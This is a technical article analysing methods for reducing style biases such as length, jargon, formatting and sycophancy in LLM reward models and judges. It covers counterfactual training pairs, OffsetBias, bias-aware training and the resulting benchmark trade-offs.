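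Adding an equal number of pairs in which the correct ornate answer beats the wrong plain one solves this problem. The gap in these pairs is *a* + *b*, and for any value of *a* the combined loss is lowest when *b* is zero. Pairs that label the two correct answers as tied also have their lowest loss when *b* is zero. Pairs that differ only in content raise *a* without changing *b*. Crome, a method for training reward models, makes such pairs by editing quality attributes. In practice the new pairs are mixed with ordinary preference data in which formatted answers often win, so the final value of *b* depends on the mixture.

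### Editing an answer or generating a wrong one

One of the two common ways to pair a good plain answer with a worse ornate one is to edit existing answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. They searched the Skywork data for preference pairs in which neither answer had the cue, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer and the label unchanged. The advantage is that the rejected answer keeps roughly its original faults, so the training data contain realistic differences in quality.

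But for training, they rewrote only the rejected answer, and only once. GPT-4o's habits therefore appear in the rejected answer of every edited pair, and a judge could lower its loss partly by penalizing them. Passing the chosen answer through a neutral rewrite would largely remove this signal. Editing can also make the label wrong. If the original answers were close in quality and the new structure makes the rejected one clearer, it may now be the better answer.

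Park and colleagues generated new wrong answers instead. They had first tried asking GPT-4 for a wrong answer with a particular bias, but found it hard to get one that was difficult enough to judge. Asking for a particular kind of error worked better, and they left GPT-4 to supply the attractive style by itself. They used two methods:

- For *off-topic* answers, GPT-4 wrote a second instruction that resembled the original but asked for something different. GPT-4 answered this second instruction, and its answer became the rejected one. The chosen answer came from a weaker model, GPT-3.5, or from an existing dataset, and responded to the original instruction.
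- For *erroneous* answers, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer that looked right but had a planned fault, such as a false fact, a missing part or irrelevant material. GPT-4 then checked that the answer really was wrong. The chosen answer came from an existing dataset.

Park and colleagues then discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge they had trained on ordinary preference data had judged correctly. This filter and the removal of failed generations eliminated about 60% of the material and left 8,504 pairs, of which 3,062 were off-topic and 5,442 erroneous.

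Filtering for difficulty makes training more efficient, but it also raises the share of mislabelled pairs. If the answer labelled wrong is actually the better one, good judges will disagree with the label, and the pair will count as difficult. For example, if 5% of the generated pairs are mislabelled, and the filter removes half of the correctly labelled pairs but none of the mislabelled ones, the mislabelled share rises to 9.5%.

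The larger problem is that the rejected answers differ from the chosen ones in several ways. They contain an error, they have a more polished style, and GPT-4 wrote 7,460 of them, or 88%, while the chosen answers come from a variety of models. A judge can therefore fit the data by finding errors, by penalising polish or by recognising GPT-4. Park and colleagues concede that they could not tell whether their judges, which improved on most biases, had learned to look for errors or to reject the qualities of GPT-4's writing. They also warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and advise using it only alongside other preference data.

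Skywork's data include OffsetBias, so the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues found to be biased had already trained on it.

Zhou and colleagues used both methods. For JudgeBiasBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash edited both answers in each pair, so both carry traces of rewriting. For their training data, GPT-4o wrote new rejected answers that contained subtle errors and displayed a named cue. Naming the cue gives more control than OffsetBias has, but the cue and the error still appear in the same answer. In one item, a user asks what 2 plus 2 is "but spooky". The chosen answer gives 4 in a spooky voice, while the rejected one says the result is undoubtedly 666. This item is meant to teach judges to resist a confident tone, but a judge can reject 666 because the arithmetic is wrong, without learning anything about confidence.

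The same model could also write a hesitant wrong answer and a confident correct one to separate confidence from correctness. The pairs would then cover all four combinations, but this would require more generation and checking.

### Checking the pairs

Any rewrite can change which answer is better, so Zhou and colleagues had a strong model check the pairs. For the benchmark, they kept an altered pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the original human preference. They started with 500 pairs for each of the nine biases that went through this filter and kept 3,004 of the 4,500.

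Damage from editing cannot explain all of that loss. The tests for gender and race bias only added a short statement of identity, such as "I am a woman", before the better answer. This barely changes the answer's quality, yet Gemini rejected 35% of the gender pairs and 41% of the race pairs. Either Gemini's judgments already differed from many of the human labels, or the identity statement itself changed them.

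The surviving pairs also seem easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 95% of the surviving gender pairs correctly before any cue was added, compared with 74% to 80% in the three test sets that Zhou and colleagues did not filter. Filtering by agreement with a strong judge makes the labels more reliable, but it removes many of the close cases where style has the most influence.

For the training data, GPT-4o checked answers it had written itself and discarded 11.9% of the items because the chosen answer no longer seemed better. In one discarded item, the user wrote "I want to argue with you". The chosen answer agreed to a civil debate and asked for a topic. The rejected answer, written to display attractive formatting, was a guide to productive argument with a heading and a series of steps. Zhou and colleagues consider the guide substantively better, which would make the label wrong. That is debatable,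 since someone who wants an argument may prefer an opponent to a guide. As with Gemini's filtering of the benchmark, if GPT-4o prefers attractive formatting, its filtering would tend to remove the items most useful for correcting that bias in a judge.

A model that checks its own work may also be too lenient. To test this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the check with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model from another family, which agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of the items. They conclude that the choice of verifier matters little. But GPT-4o approved 88.1% of the items, so a verifier that approved everything would have agreed with it more often, assuming the comparison covered all the generated items. Agreement of 83.7% is therefore weak evidence that the two models found the same items faulty.

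Human review is better evidence than this check. Two doctoral students examined 100 training items that had passed it, spread over seven cues. They found the intended cue in 87% and the original quality order intact in 96%. For 100 benchmark items, the figures were 95% and 97%. Among the training items, the cue was missing most often for concreteness, where the students found it in 10 of 14.

The high figures for preserved quality have two limitations. The students could see the original preference label while deciding, which may have made them more likely to confirm it. They were also instructed never to treat the added cue as a reason to prefer an answer. That instruction assumes the cue should have zero effect, so the review could not detect cases where a list or heading made an answer more useful.

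Zhou and colleagues also measured what the check contributes by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the unfiltered data. It did worse on JudgeBiasBench and on three of four general tests of judging, with the largest drop on RewardBench. It lost 1.3 points on RMB and 0.9 on RM-Bench, but gained 0.8 on JudgeBench. Differences of about a point could be chance variation between training runs, but the overall direction suggests that removing doubtful pairs is worth the extra model calls.

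## Training a judge against a named style cue

The simplest way to use counterfactual pairs is to choose one style cue, add training pairs in which the answer with that cue is worse, and fine-tune the judge on them. The added pairs make the cue less useful for predicting which answer is labeled better.

The number of added pairs matters as well as their content. The list bonus of 0.64 calculated earlier came from Skywork pairs in which only one answer was a list. In 1,000 such pairs, lists win 655 and lose 345. If a developer adds 310 pairs in which the list loses, wins and losses are equal and the best bonus is zero. Adding 620 such pairs instead makes the best bonus −0.39, so a list counts against an answer.

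### OffsetBias

Park and colleagues took this approach in 2024, although they targeted a group of biases instead of a single cue. To find out what misleads judges, they ran six existing models on published tests, looked for patterns in the wrong verdicts and checked each pattern on further examples. After confirming six patterns, they built EvalBiasBench, which contains 80 test cases in which the wrong answer displays one of them.

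The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a generative judge twice, once on 268,000 ordinary preference examples and once on the same examples plus the 8,504 OffsetBias pairs, which made up about 3% of the mixture. They also trained a copy of an existing reward model on OffsetBias and part of the original data, then blended the copy's weights with the old ones to preserve the effects of earlier training. The table gives the accuracy of the generative judge and the reward model without and with OffsetBias.

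| Bias | What the misleading wrong answer does | Cases | Generative judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Runs longer | 17 | 76.5% → 85.3% | 41.2% → 82.4% |
| Concreteness | Cites sources, numbers or technical terms | 14 | 92.9% → 100% | 100% → 92.9% |
| Empty reference | Invents a text that the user forgot to supply | 13 | 34.6% → 92.3% | 53.8% → 46.2% |
| Content continuation | Continues the supplied text instead of following the instruction | 12 | 83.3% → 95.8% | 91.7% → 100% |
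| Nested instruction | Answers a question inside the supplied text | 12 | 29.2% → 50.0% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Familiar knowledge | Repeats a well-known fact or saying instead of what the user asked for | 12 | 75.0% → 83.3% | 91.7% → 58.3% |
| All | | 80 | 66.3% → 85.0% | 71.3% → 77.5% |

Only two of the six rows, length and concreteness, test style cues. In the other four, the wrong answer does a different task from the one the user asked for, so part of the improvement is in understanding instructions. Most of the generative judge's improvement on length came from the ordinary preference data, which had already raised its accuracy from 23.5% to 76.5%.

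The percentages also rest on very few cases. Park and colleagues counted each case twice, once for each order of the answers, but a reward model scores answers one at a time, so the order doesn't affect its scores. Overall, it got five more of the 80 cases right. It gained seven of the 17 cases on length and lost four of the 12 on familiar knowledge. Park and colleagues take the drop on familiar knowledge as a sign that their method may not cover every bias.

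Larger tests were also mixed. On RewardBench, the reward model's accuracy rose from 65.1% to 80.7% on the Chat Hard subset, where many wrong answers look good. On the ordinary Chat subset, it fell from 99.4% to 97.2%, or from two errors in 358 pairs to ten. The model would produce this pattern if it had begun to mark down polished answers.

The generative judge's accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark in which many of the wrong answers are well presented, rose from 69.1% to 81.4% with every test pair weighted equally. When Park and colleagues left the off-topic pairs out of the training data, accuracy was only 67.2%. The gain depended on those pairs, which they had made by adapting the method used to build one of LLMBar's subsets. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the judge would resist other kinds of misleading answer.

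Later tests still found the old biases. Reward models trained on the Skywork data, about a tenth of which is OffsetBias, preferred the longer version in 60.1% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, far more often than people did. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found that biases toward length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. OffsetBias clearly did not remove the length bias, but measuring how much it helped would require a model trained on the same Skywork data without it.

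### Rewriting the rejected answer

To target one cue at a time, Bharadwaj and colleagues built separate training data for each of their five cues. They used the edited Skywork pairs described earlier, in which GPT-4o had added the cue to the rejected answer and the original chosen answer remained the preferred one. Before the editing, they labelled the answers for the cue and kept only pairs in which neither answer had it. For structure and jargon, they mixed in examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data closer to ordinary conversations. They then fine-tuned their four Skywork-trained reward models on this data.

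In a pair of answers about exercise, for instance, the edit might replace a mention of blood pressure in the weaker answer with "hemodynamic homeostasis" and leave the better answer in plain words. A reward model that gives credit for jargon will score the weaker answer too high, and minimizing the loss will reduce that credit.

The selection rule takes no account of what the user wanted. GPT-4o also labels whether the query calls for a list and whether it is technical, but the rule uses only the labels for the answers. The data can therefore include a pair in which the user asked for a list, neither original answer gave one, and the version with a list added loses. As written, the rule also doesn't work for length, because Bharadwaj and colleagues define the longer answer in a pair as the one with the cue. Requiring that neither answer have the cue would select only pairs of equal length.

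The training data for each cue consist of the rewritten pairs and any Chatbot Arena examples, without the rest of the Skywork collection. Length, sycophancy and vagueness got no Arena examples, so the losing answer in every pair for those cues is the one with the cue. Park and colleagues had advised against using their own counterexamples this way. The light training limits the effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues made three passes over the data with LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

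They also limited inputs to 512 tokens, slightly under 400 English words. If their code cut off longer inputs, as is usual, the ends of the longest answers never reached the models, which would especially weaken the training on length.

### What changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues report that, averaged over the five cues, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the absolute gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. The changes differed greatly between cues. The table gives them in percentage points, with the paper's 95% intervals.

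| Cue | Usable pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 98 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.8 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 91 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.1 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 89 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | 85 | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | 95 | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

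Skew fell for every cue, as expected from training data in which the response with the cue is the rejected one. It fell to about 22% for jargon, close to the human figure of 20.9%, and to about 45% for length, still well above the human 33.7%. However, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

### Which changes exceed the sampling error

The intervals are wide because people judged only 100 pairs per cue, and some of those ended without a clear winner. If a judge disagrees with people on a share *p*₁ of *n* pairs before training and *p*₂ after it, the standard error of the change is

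$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For structure, *p*₁ is 0.126, *p*₂ is 0.173 and *n* is 95, which gives a standard error of 5.2 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points, so a rise of 4.7 points could easily be chance. Among the changes in miscalibration, only the drops for vagueness and jargon are distinguishable from zero by this standard. For skew, the drop for length is also distinguishable from zero, though barely.

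This formula is too cautious in one respect, because it treats the verdicts before and after training as separate samples when both come from the same pairs. A paired comparison would look only at the verdicts that changed. For structure, a 10-point drop in skew means that at least nine or ten of the 95 verdicts changed. If a single judge had changed only that many, the margin of error on its miscalibration would shrink to about 6 points, which is still larger than the observed 4.7-point rise. The same reasoning gives margins of about 8 points for length and 6 for sycophancy, also larger than the observed changes. Averaging over four reward models could narrow these margins further, but determining whether the changes exceed sampling error would require the verdicts on individual pairs.

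Miscalibration fell by an average of 6.9 points, but the margin of error is about 6 points if the errors for the five cues are independent. The decrease came entirely from vagueness and jargon, while miscalibration for the other three cues rose by an average of 1.7 points.

The result is clearest for vagueness, but vagueness is also the least like a style cue. The vague version has less detail, so a judge that learns to reject it has partly learned to prefer answers with more content. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that the method can remove a preference for presentation alone. The researchers also cast the votes on this cue themselves.

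For jargon, the improvement seems to come from the models choosing technical language less often, with little sign that they learned when people want it. A judge that chose at random would reduce its disagreement with people from about 49% to about 34% if it lowered its rate of choosing jargon from 47.5% to 21.7%. That 15-point drop would require no better judgment about any particular pair, and the observed drop was 17 points. For length, the same calculation gives a drop of 5 points, and the observed drop was 3.4.

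This helps a developer who wants a reward model to stop encouraging jargon in general. It would not help much with the cardiologist who wants the precise terms, because the training pairs don't connect jargon to the reader's needs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model with the model it started from, but not with one given the same amount of extra training on the unedited pairs. That control would have shown how much of each change came from the added cue and how much from further training on those queries.

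### Why two cues got worse

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two rises in miscalibration to overcorrection. Before training, the models' skew toward structure matched people's, and their skew toward sycophancy was smaller than people's. Training reduced both anyway, because one-sided pairs don't show how much people like a cue.

The arithmetic for structure supports this account. People and models both preferred the structured version in roughly nine pairs out of ten and disagreed in only 12.6% of pairs, so when a model chose the structured version, people agreed about 93% of the time. Suppose training switches a random set of these verdicts to plain, equal to 10% of all verdicts. About 9.3% of all verdicts would become errors and 0.7% would become correct, so disagreement with people would rise by 8.6 points. The observed rise was only 4.7 points. The models may have switched on pairs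 where structure helped less, or the difference may be noise.

The explanation predicts a much smaller rise for sycophancy. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, so switching a verdict away from it is wrong only slightly more often than it is right. The same calculation gives a rise of about 2 points, compared with the observed 3.8. The explanation is plausible, but neither observed rise exceeds the sampling error, so the data are only a weak test of it.

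A developer could avoid the problem by measuring human skew first. The model's skew differed from people's by about 26 points for length and 27 for jargon, and training brought it closer to theirs on both cues. For structure the gap was near zero, so any reduction in the model's skew would widen it, even though that reduction would count as progress toward a zero-effect target.

### Several cues at once

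Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the combined training pairs for length, jargon and vagueness. A developer would normally want one judge that handles several cues, which is the aim of Zhou and colleagues' bias-aware training.

| Cue | Skew before | Skew after joint training | Human skew | Miscalibration, trained alone | Miscalibration, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
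| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | just over 23% | 20.9% | −17.1 | −15.1 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | not stated | −22.8 | −17.9 |

The joint model did about as well as the separate ones on length and jargon. It did 5 points worse on vagueness, but that is well within the error on 98 pairs. So the three corrections do not seem to interfere with one another much.

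But Bharadwaj and colleagues chose these three cues because they had already improved in the separate runs, and they tested the joint model on the same kind of pairs. The result therefore makes joint training look somewhat better than it is. It also doesn't show what would happen if the pool included structure, where the models already agreed with people. Training on vagueness and structure together could produce conflicting signals, since a list of brief points is often both vague and structured.

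They ran the models on RewardBench to check general ability. They present the scores before and after each single-cue run in a bar chart and describe them as essentially unchanged. The joint run lowered scores by about 0.9% on average. They acknowledge that RewardBench only coarsely measures how useful a reward model is in practice.

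## What the repair costs in accuracy on content

Bharadwaj and colleagues' joint training lowered scores on RewardBench by about 0.9%. Whether that is a small loss in exchange for a less biased judge depends on what the benchmark contains and which judge is used for comparison.

### Retained accuracy

*Retained accuracy* is a debiased judge's accuracy on tests of content, compared with the accuracy of the same judge trained without the debiasing data:

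$$\Delta = A_{\text{debiased}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

The control matters because fine-tuning usually improves a judge overall. For example, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a debiased generative judge. This raised its accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of factual and logical correctness, from 37.1% of pairs to 49.7%. But the same training without the debiasing data produced a judge that got 53.4% right, so the debiased judge was 3.7 points less accurate than this control.

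A test of content also has to keep style from indicating which answer is better. If the better answers tend to be longer or better formatted, a judge that favours such answers gets some pairs right because of style. Debiasing then lowers the judge's accuracy on the test, even if the judge recognises errors as well as before.

### What the content benchmarks contain

Five benchmarks are relevant here. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the oldest, was assembled from existing datasets, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with harder material. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) contains difficult questions with verifiable answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately varies style. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind JudgeBiasBench) covers a wide range of everyday requests.

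| Benchmark | Contents | Source of the labels | Control for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs: chat 358, hard chat 456, safety 740, reasoning 1,431 | Existing datasets, with human checks | None |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts: factuality 475, precise instructions 160, mathematics 183, safety 450, focus 495, ties 102 | Automatic checks, model judges and manual checks | None |
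| RM-Bench | About 1,300 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, with six answers each | Human checks, unit tests and reference answers | Every answer in three styles |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs: knowledge 154, reasoning 98, mathematics 56, coding 42 | Reference answers and unit tests | One model wrote both answers |
| RMB | More than 18,000 pairs from 49 scenarios | Scores from GPT-4 | None |

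In RewardBench, the better and worse answers often come from different writers. One chat subset pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and the mathematics subset pairs reference solutions with incorrect ones from a language model. A judge can get many of these pairs right by recognising the writer. In the hard chat pairs, doing so often leads it to the worse answer, so debiasing can lower the score on one section and raise it on another, as happened with the OffsetBias reward model.

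RewardBench 2 gives the judge four answers to most prompts, only one of them correct, so random guessing scores 25%. Its "ties" section uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a judge has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the correct answers. This is the only part of the five benchmarks that tests whether a judge scores equally good answers similarly.

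The main reason to be cautious about RMB's results is that its labels come from GPT-4 Turbo, which scored each answer on a five-point scale. The higher-scoring answer in a pair counts as the better one. When Zhou, Zheng and colleagues had people compare a sample of the pairs, the people agreed with the labels 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, so a judge that stops preferring them may agree with GPT-4 less often without judging content any worse.

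Human votes have a similar problem. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* measures agreement with public votes separately from accuracy on questions with verifiable answers. The OffsetBias reward model averaged 64% on the verifiable questions, second among the reward models. On public votes about hard prompts it scored 59.1%, slightly below a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just picks the longer answer and which scored only 46% on the verifiable questions. Without a matched control, we can't tell how much of this pattern comes from the OffsetBias data, but a successful repair could clearly lower a judge's score on a test based on votes.

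JudgeBench avoids both problems. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times, checked the answers automatically, and kept the questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Each pair contains one of each, both written by GPT-4o, so style is little help in telling which is correct. The pairs are also hard to judge, because a model that cannot reliably solve a problem struggles to recognise the solution. GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly and solved 54.6% of the problems itself.

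In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, scores on JudgeBench are not comparable between generative judges and reward models. Generative judges see each JudgeBench pair twice, once in each order, and got credit in these experiments only if they chose the correct answer both times, so a judge that guessed would score about 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately and would get 50% by guessing.

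### Style in the RM-Bench average

For RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote most of the answers in its usual style, detailed and with markdown. It then removed the markdown for a plain version and summarised the plain version for a concise one. Each prompt has three correct and three wrong versions, and pairing each correct one with each wrong one gives nine comparisons. *Normal accuracy* covers the three in which both answers have the same style. *Easy accuracy* covers the three in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and *hard accuracy* covers the three in which the wrong answer does.

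On RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on the Skywork data, was right on 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, for an average of 70.1%. If style had no effect on the scores it gives, all three figures and their average would be near 74.7%. Debiasing could therefore raise the average by more than 4 points without making the model any better at spotting errors. Normal accuracy is a much better measure of how much accuracy a model keeps after debiasing, because in normal comparisons any bonus for style applies equally to both answers and cancels out.

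Two judges with opposite strengths can also have nearly the same average. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested a reward model based on Qwen2-7B that averaged 64.9%, with 90.7% on easy comparisons and 34.5% on hard ones. The chat model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct averaged 64.8%, with 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones.

An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. Coding makes up 42 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, so a judge that fell from 60% to 40% on coding and held steady elsewhere would lose only 2.4 points overall. Two of the reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored 59.4% overall, but one was 8 points better on reasoning and 6.5 points worse on knowledge. On RewardBench 2, a 70-billion-parameter reward model and Claude Opus 4 both averaged 76.5%, but the reward model scored 74.1% on factuality and Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%.

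A hidden weakness matters most when the judge trains another model. LMArena used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and collected 12,190 public votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted those votes better than its average accuracy did, with a peak correlation of 0.80. LMArena explains that the model being trained can exploit a reward model's weakness in any domain. Nine reward models are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible.

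### Bias-aware training

Zhou and colleagues' *bias-aware training* covers many biases at once. They trained judges from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary preference pairs and on wrong answers that GPT-4o wrote to display a particular bias. They used different methods for the two kinds of judge.

The generative judge first learned by imitation. For 100 examples of each bias, GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and a verdict, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the judge to reproduce that text by minimising

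$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the judging prompt and *y*ₜ is the next token (a word or part of one) in GPT-4o's text. The loss is low when the judge gives a high probability to each token, given the ones before it.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the judge writes its own verdicts. It wrote four per prompt. A verdict earned 1 point if it matched the label and 0 if not, minus half a point if the format was wrong. GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group to get an *advantage* *A*ᵢ, which is positive for verdicts that did better than the group's average. Training then maximises

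$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here *G* is the group size and ρᵢ measures how much more likely verdict *i* has become since the judge wrote it. The clipping removes the incentive to change that likelihood by much in a single step, and the last term penalises drift from the initial model.

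If three of four verdicts on a prompt are right, the average reward is 0.75. Training makes the three right ones a little more likely and the wrong one considerably less likely. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to training. The reward depends only on the verdict and its format, so a judge that rejects a wrong answer for its confident tone gets the same reward as one that finds the error.

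For the reward models, Zhou and colleagues used a loss called InfoNCE, which compares the chosen answer with all the rejected ones together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log\frac{e^{r^+/\tau}}{e^{r^+/\tau} + e^{r^-/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\tilde r_i/\tau}}$$

*r*⁺ is the score of the chosen answer, *r*⁻ the score of the ordinary rejected answer, and each *r̃*ᵢ the score of a rejected answer that displays a bias. The temperature τ, set to 0.5, controls how much small differences in score count. With no biased answers and τ set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry loss.

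If the chosen answer scores 2.0, the ordinary rejected one 1.0 and a biased one 1.5, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. The biased answer makes up 24% of the denominator and the ordinary one 9%, so training pushes the biased answer's score down almost three times as hard as the ordinary one's.

The control reward models were trained on ordinary pairs with a *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − (*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)), which is zero once the chosen answer scores at least one point higher than the rejected one. The control for the generative judge was trained with SFT and GRPO, without the debiasing data.

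### What changed in the main comparisons

| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-7B reward model | Llama-3.1-8B reward model | Qwen2.5-7B generative judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 33.3 → 12.2 | 31.2 → 9.3 | 20.7 → 10.8 |
| RewardBench | 89.9 → 90.6 | 89.4 → 89.9 | 80.4 → 79.7 |
| JudgeBench | 60.9 → 58.3 | 60.6 → 56.6 | 53.4 → 49.7 |
| RMB | 71.0 → 71.6 | 72.1 → 73.0 | 61.6 → 60.7 |
| RM-Bench | 69.8 → 71.3 | 67.3 → 70.1 | 61.8 → 59.3 |
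| Unaltered JudgeBiasBench pairs | 77.0 → 75.5 | 79.8 → 77.2 | 73.1 → 72.1 |

The reduction in bias is large. Adding OffsetBias data to the ordinary pairs instead left BSR at 29.6%, 27.7% and 20.5%. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the general benchmarks that the judges become more robust without losing general ability.

That conclusion fits the reward models better than the generative judge, which scored lower on all four general benchmarks. Even for the reward models, removing a style bonus would be expected to raise RM-Bench scores whether or not they judge content as well as before. Normal accuracy would show whether they do, but Zhou and colleagues report only RM-Bench's overall score. JudgeBench is the only benchmark on which all three judges did worse, and style is less helpful for picking the better answer there than on the other three.

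All three also did worse on the unaltered pairs from JudgeBiasBench, where the labels come from people. The Llama reward model's drop of 2.6 points is larger than the sampling error of about 2 points on 3,004 pairs. But people's preferences go along with style to some extent, so the drop mixes any loss on content with the loss of a useful shortcut. (The debiased judges became more accurate on the altered pairs than on these, which may be a sign of overcorrection.)

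### How much debiasing data to add

Zhou and colleagues then varied the share of debiasing data. In the table, 1:4 means one debiasing pair for every four ordinary pairs, the ratio used in their main experiment.

| Ratio, generative judge | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:4 | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| 1:4 | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
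| 2:4 | 15.1% | 75.0% | 48.3% | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| 3:4 | 11.1% | 72.3% | 51.7% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| 4:4 | 11.9% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 53.2% | 56.5% |

The first portion of debiasing data produced the whole reduction in BSR, and the rest only lowered accuracy. Between 0:4 and 4:4, the judge lost 8.4 points on RMB and 5.2 on RewardBench, both far more than sampling error on benchmarks of that size. The RMB loss could partly reflect disagreement with GPT-4's scores, but RewardBench's labels don't come from those scores. If the total amount of training data stayed the same, the judge at 4:4 was also trained on only half as many ordinary pairs, which would account for part of the decline.

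Zhou and colleagues suggest that too much counterfactual data dilutes the signal about quality and makes the judge overfit to the biases. This is plausible because training mostly on planted errors gives the judge few examples of the ordinary differences between two reasonable answers.

Training the Qwen reward model with one biased rejected answer for each ordinary one cut its BSR from 30.4% to 12.2%. Using four cut it only slightly further, to 11.3%. Accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 62.3% to 58.3% with one biased answer and 57.1% with four, while accuracy on RMB fell from 72.6% to 71.6% and then 71.3%. RewardBench and RM-Bench scores rose with one biased answer but lost part of that gain with four.

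### Whether the data or the training method causes the loss

The main comparison for the reward models changes both the loss and the training data. The control used a hinge loss on ordinary data, while the debiased model used InfoNCE on the larger set. Zhou and colleagues separated the two changes in a further experiment on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Loss | Debiasing data | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
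|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | no | 33.3% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Hinge | yes | 14.4% | 88.9% | 63.1% | 71.6% | 71.2% |
| InfoNCE | no | 30.4% | 87.4% | 62.3% | 72.6% | 67.5% |
| InfoNCE | yes | 12.2% | 90.6% | 58.3% | 71.6% | 71.3% |

The debiasing data account for nearly all of the reduction in BSR with either loss function. But on JudgeBench, adding the data raised accuracy from 60.9% to 63.1% with the hinge loss and lowered it from 62.3% to 58.3% with InfoNCE. The data alone therefore can't explain the drop in accuracy.

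One possible reason is that the hinge loss has no further effect once the chosen answer scores a point higher, while InfoNCE keeps lowering the scores of the biased answers. If those answers share features with good ones, such as specific detail, lowering their scores further could make the judge worse at recognizing quality. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and the difference may be chance. On these figures, a developer who cared about difficult reasoning would choose the hinge loss with the debiasing data and accept results 2.2 points worse on BSR and 1.7 points worse on RewardBench.

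In separate experiments on the generative judge, SFT alone barely reduced BSR, from the untrained model's 26.9% to 26.4%, while GRPO alone brought it to 12.7%, so most of the reduction came from reinforcement learning. Accuracy on JudgeBench was sensitive to other training choices. It was 49.7% when GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for the SFT stage, 42.3% with DeepSeek-R1, 40.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 45.4% without any written reasoning. Removing the penalty for a wrong format lowered JudgeBench accuracy to 42.9% but raised RMB from 60.7% to 63.4%.

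All of these judges trained on the debiasing data, so the differences between them come from other parts of the training setup. The largest difference is 9 points, more than twice the 3.7 points that separate the debiased generative judge from its control. BSR jumps to 15.1% at a ratio of 2:4, between two lower values, which also suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

### Testing for a tolerable loss

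JudgeBench has only 350 pairs. The Qwen reward model's drop from 60.9% to 58.3% is nine fewer correct verdicts, 204 instead of 213. The Llama reward model got 14 fewer right, and the generative judge 13 fewer.

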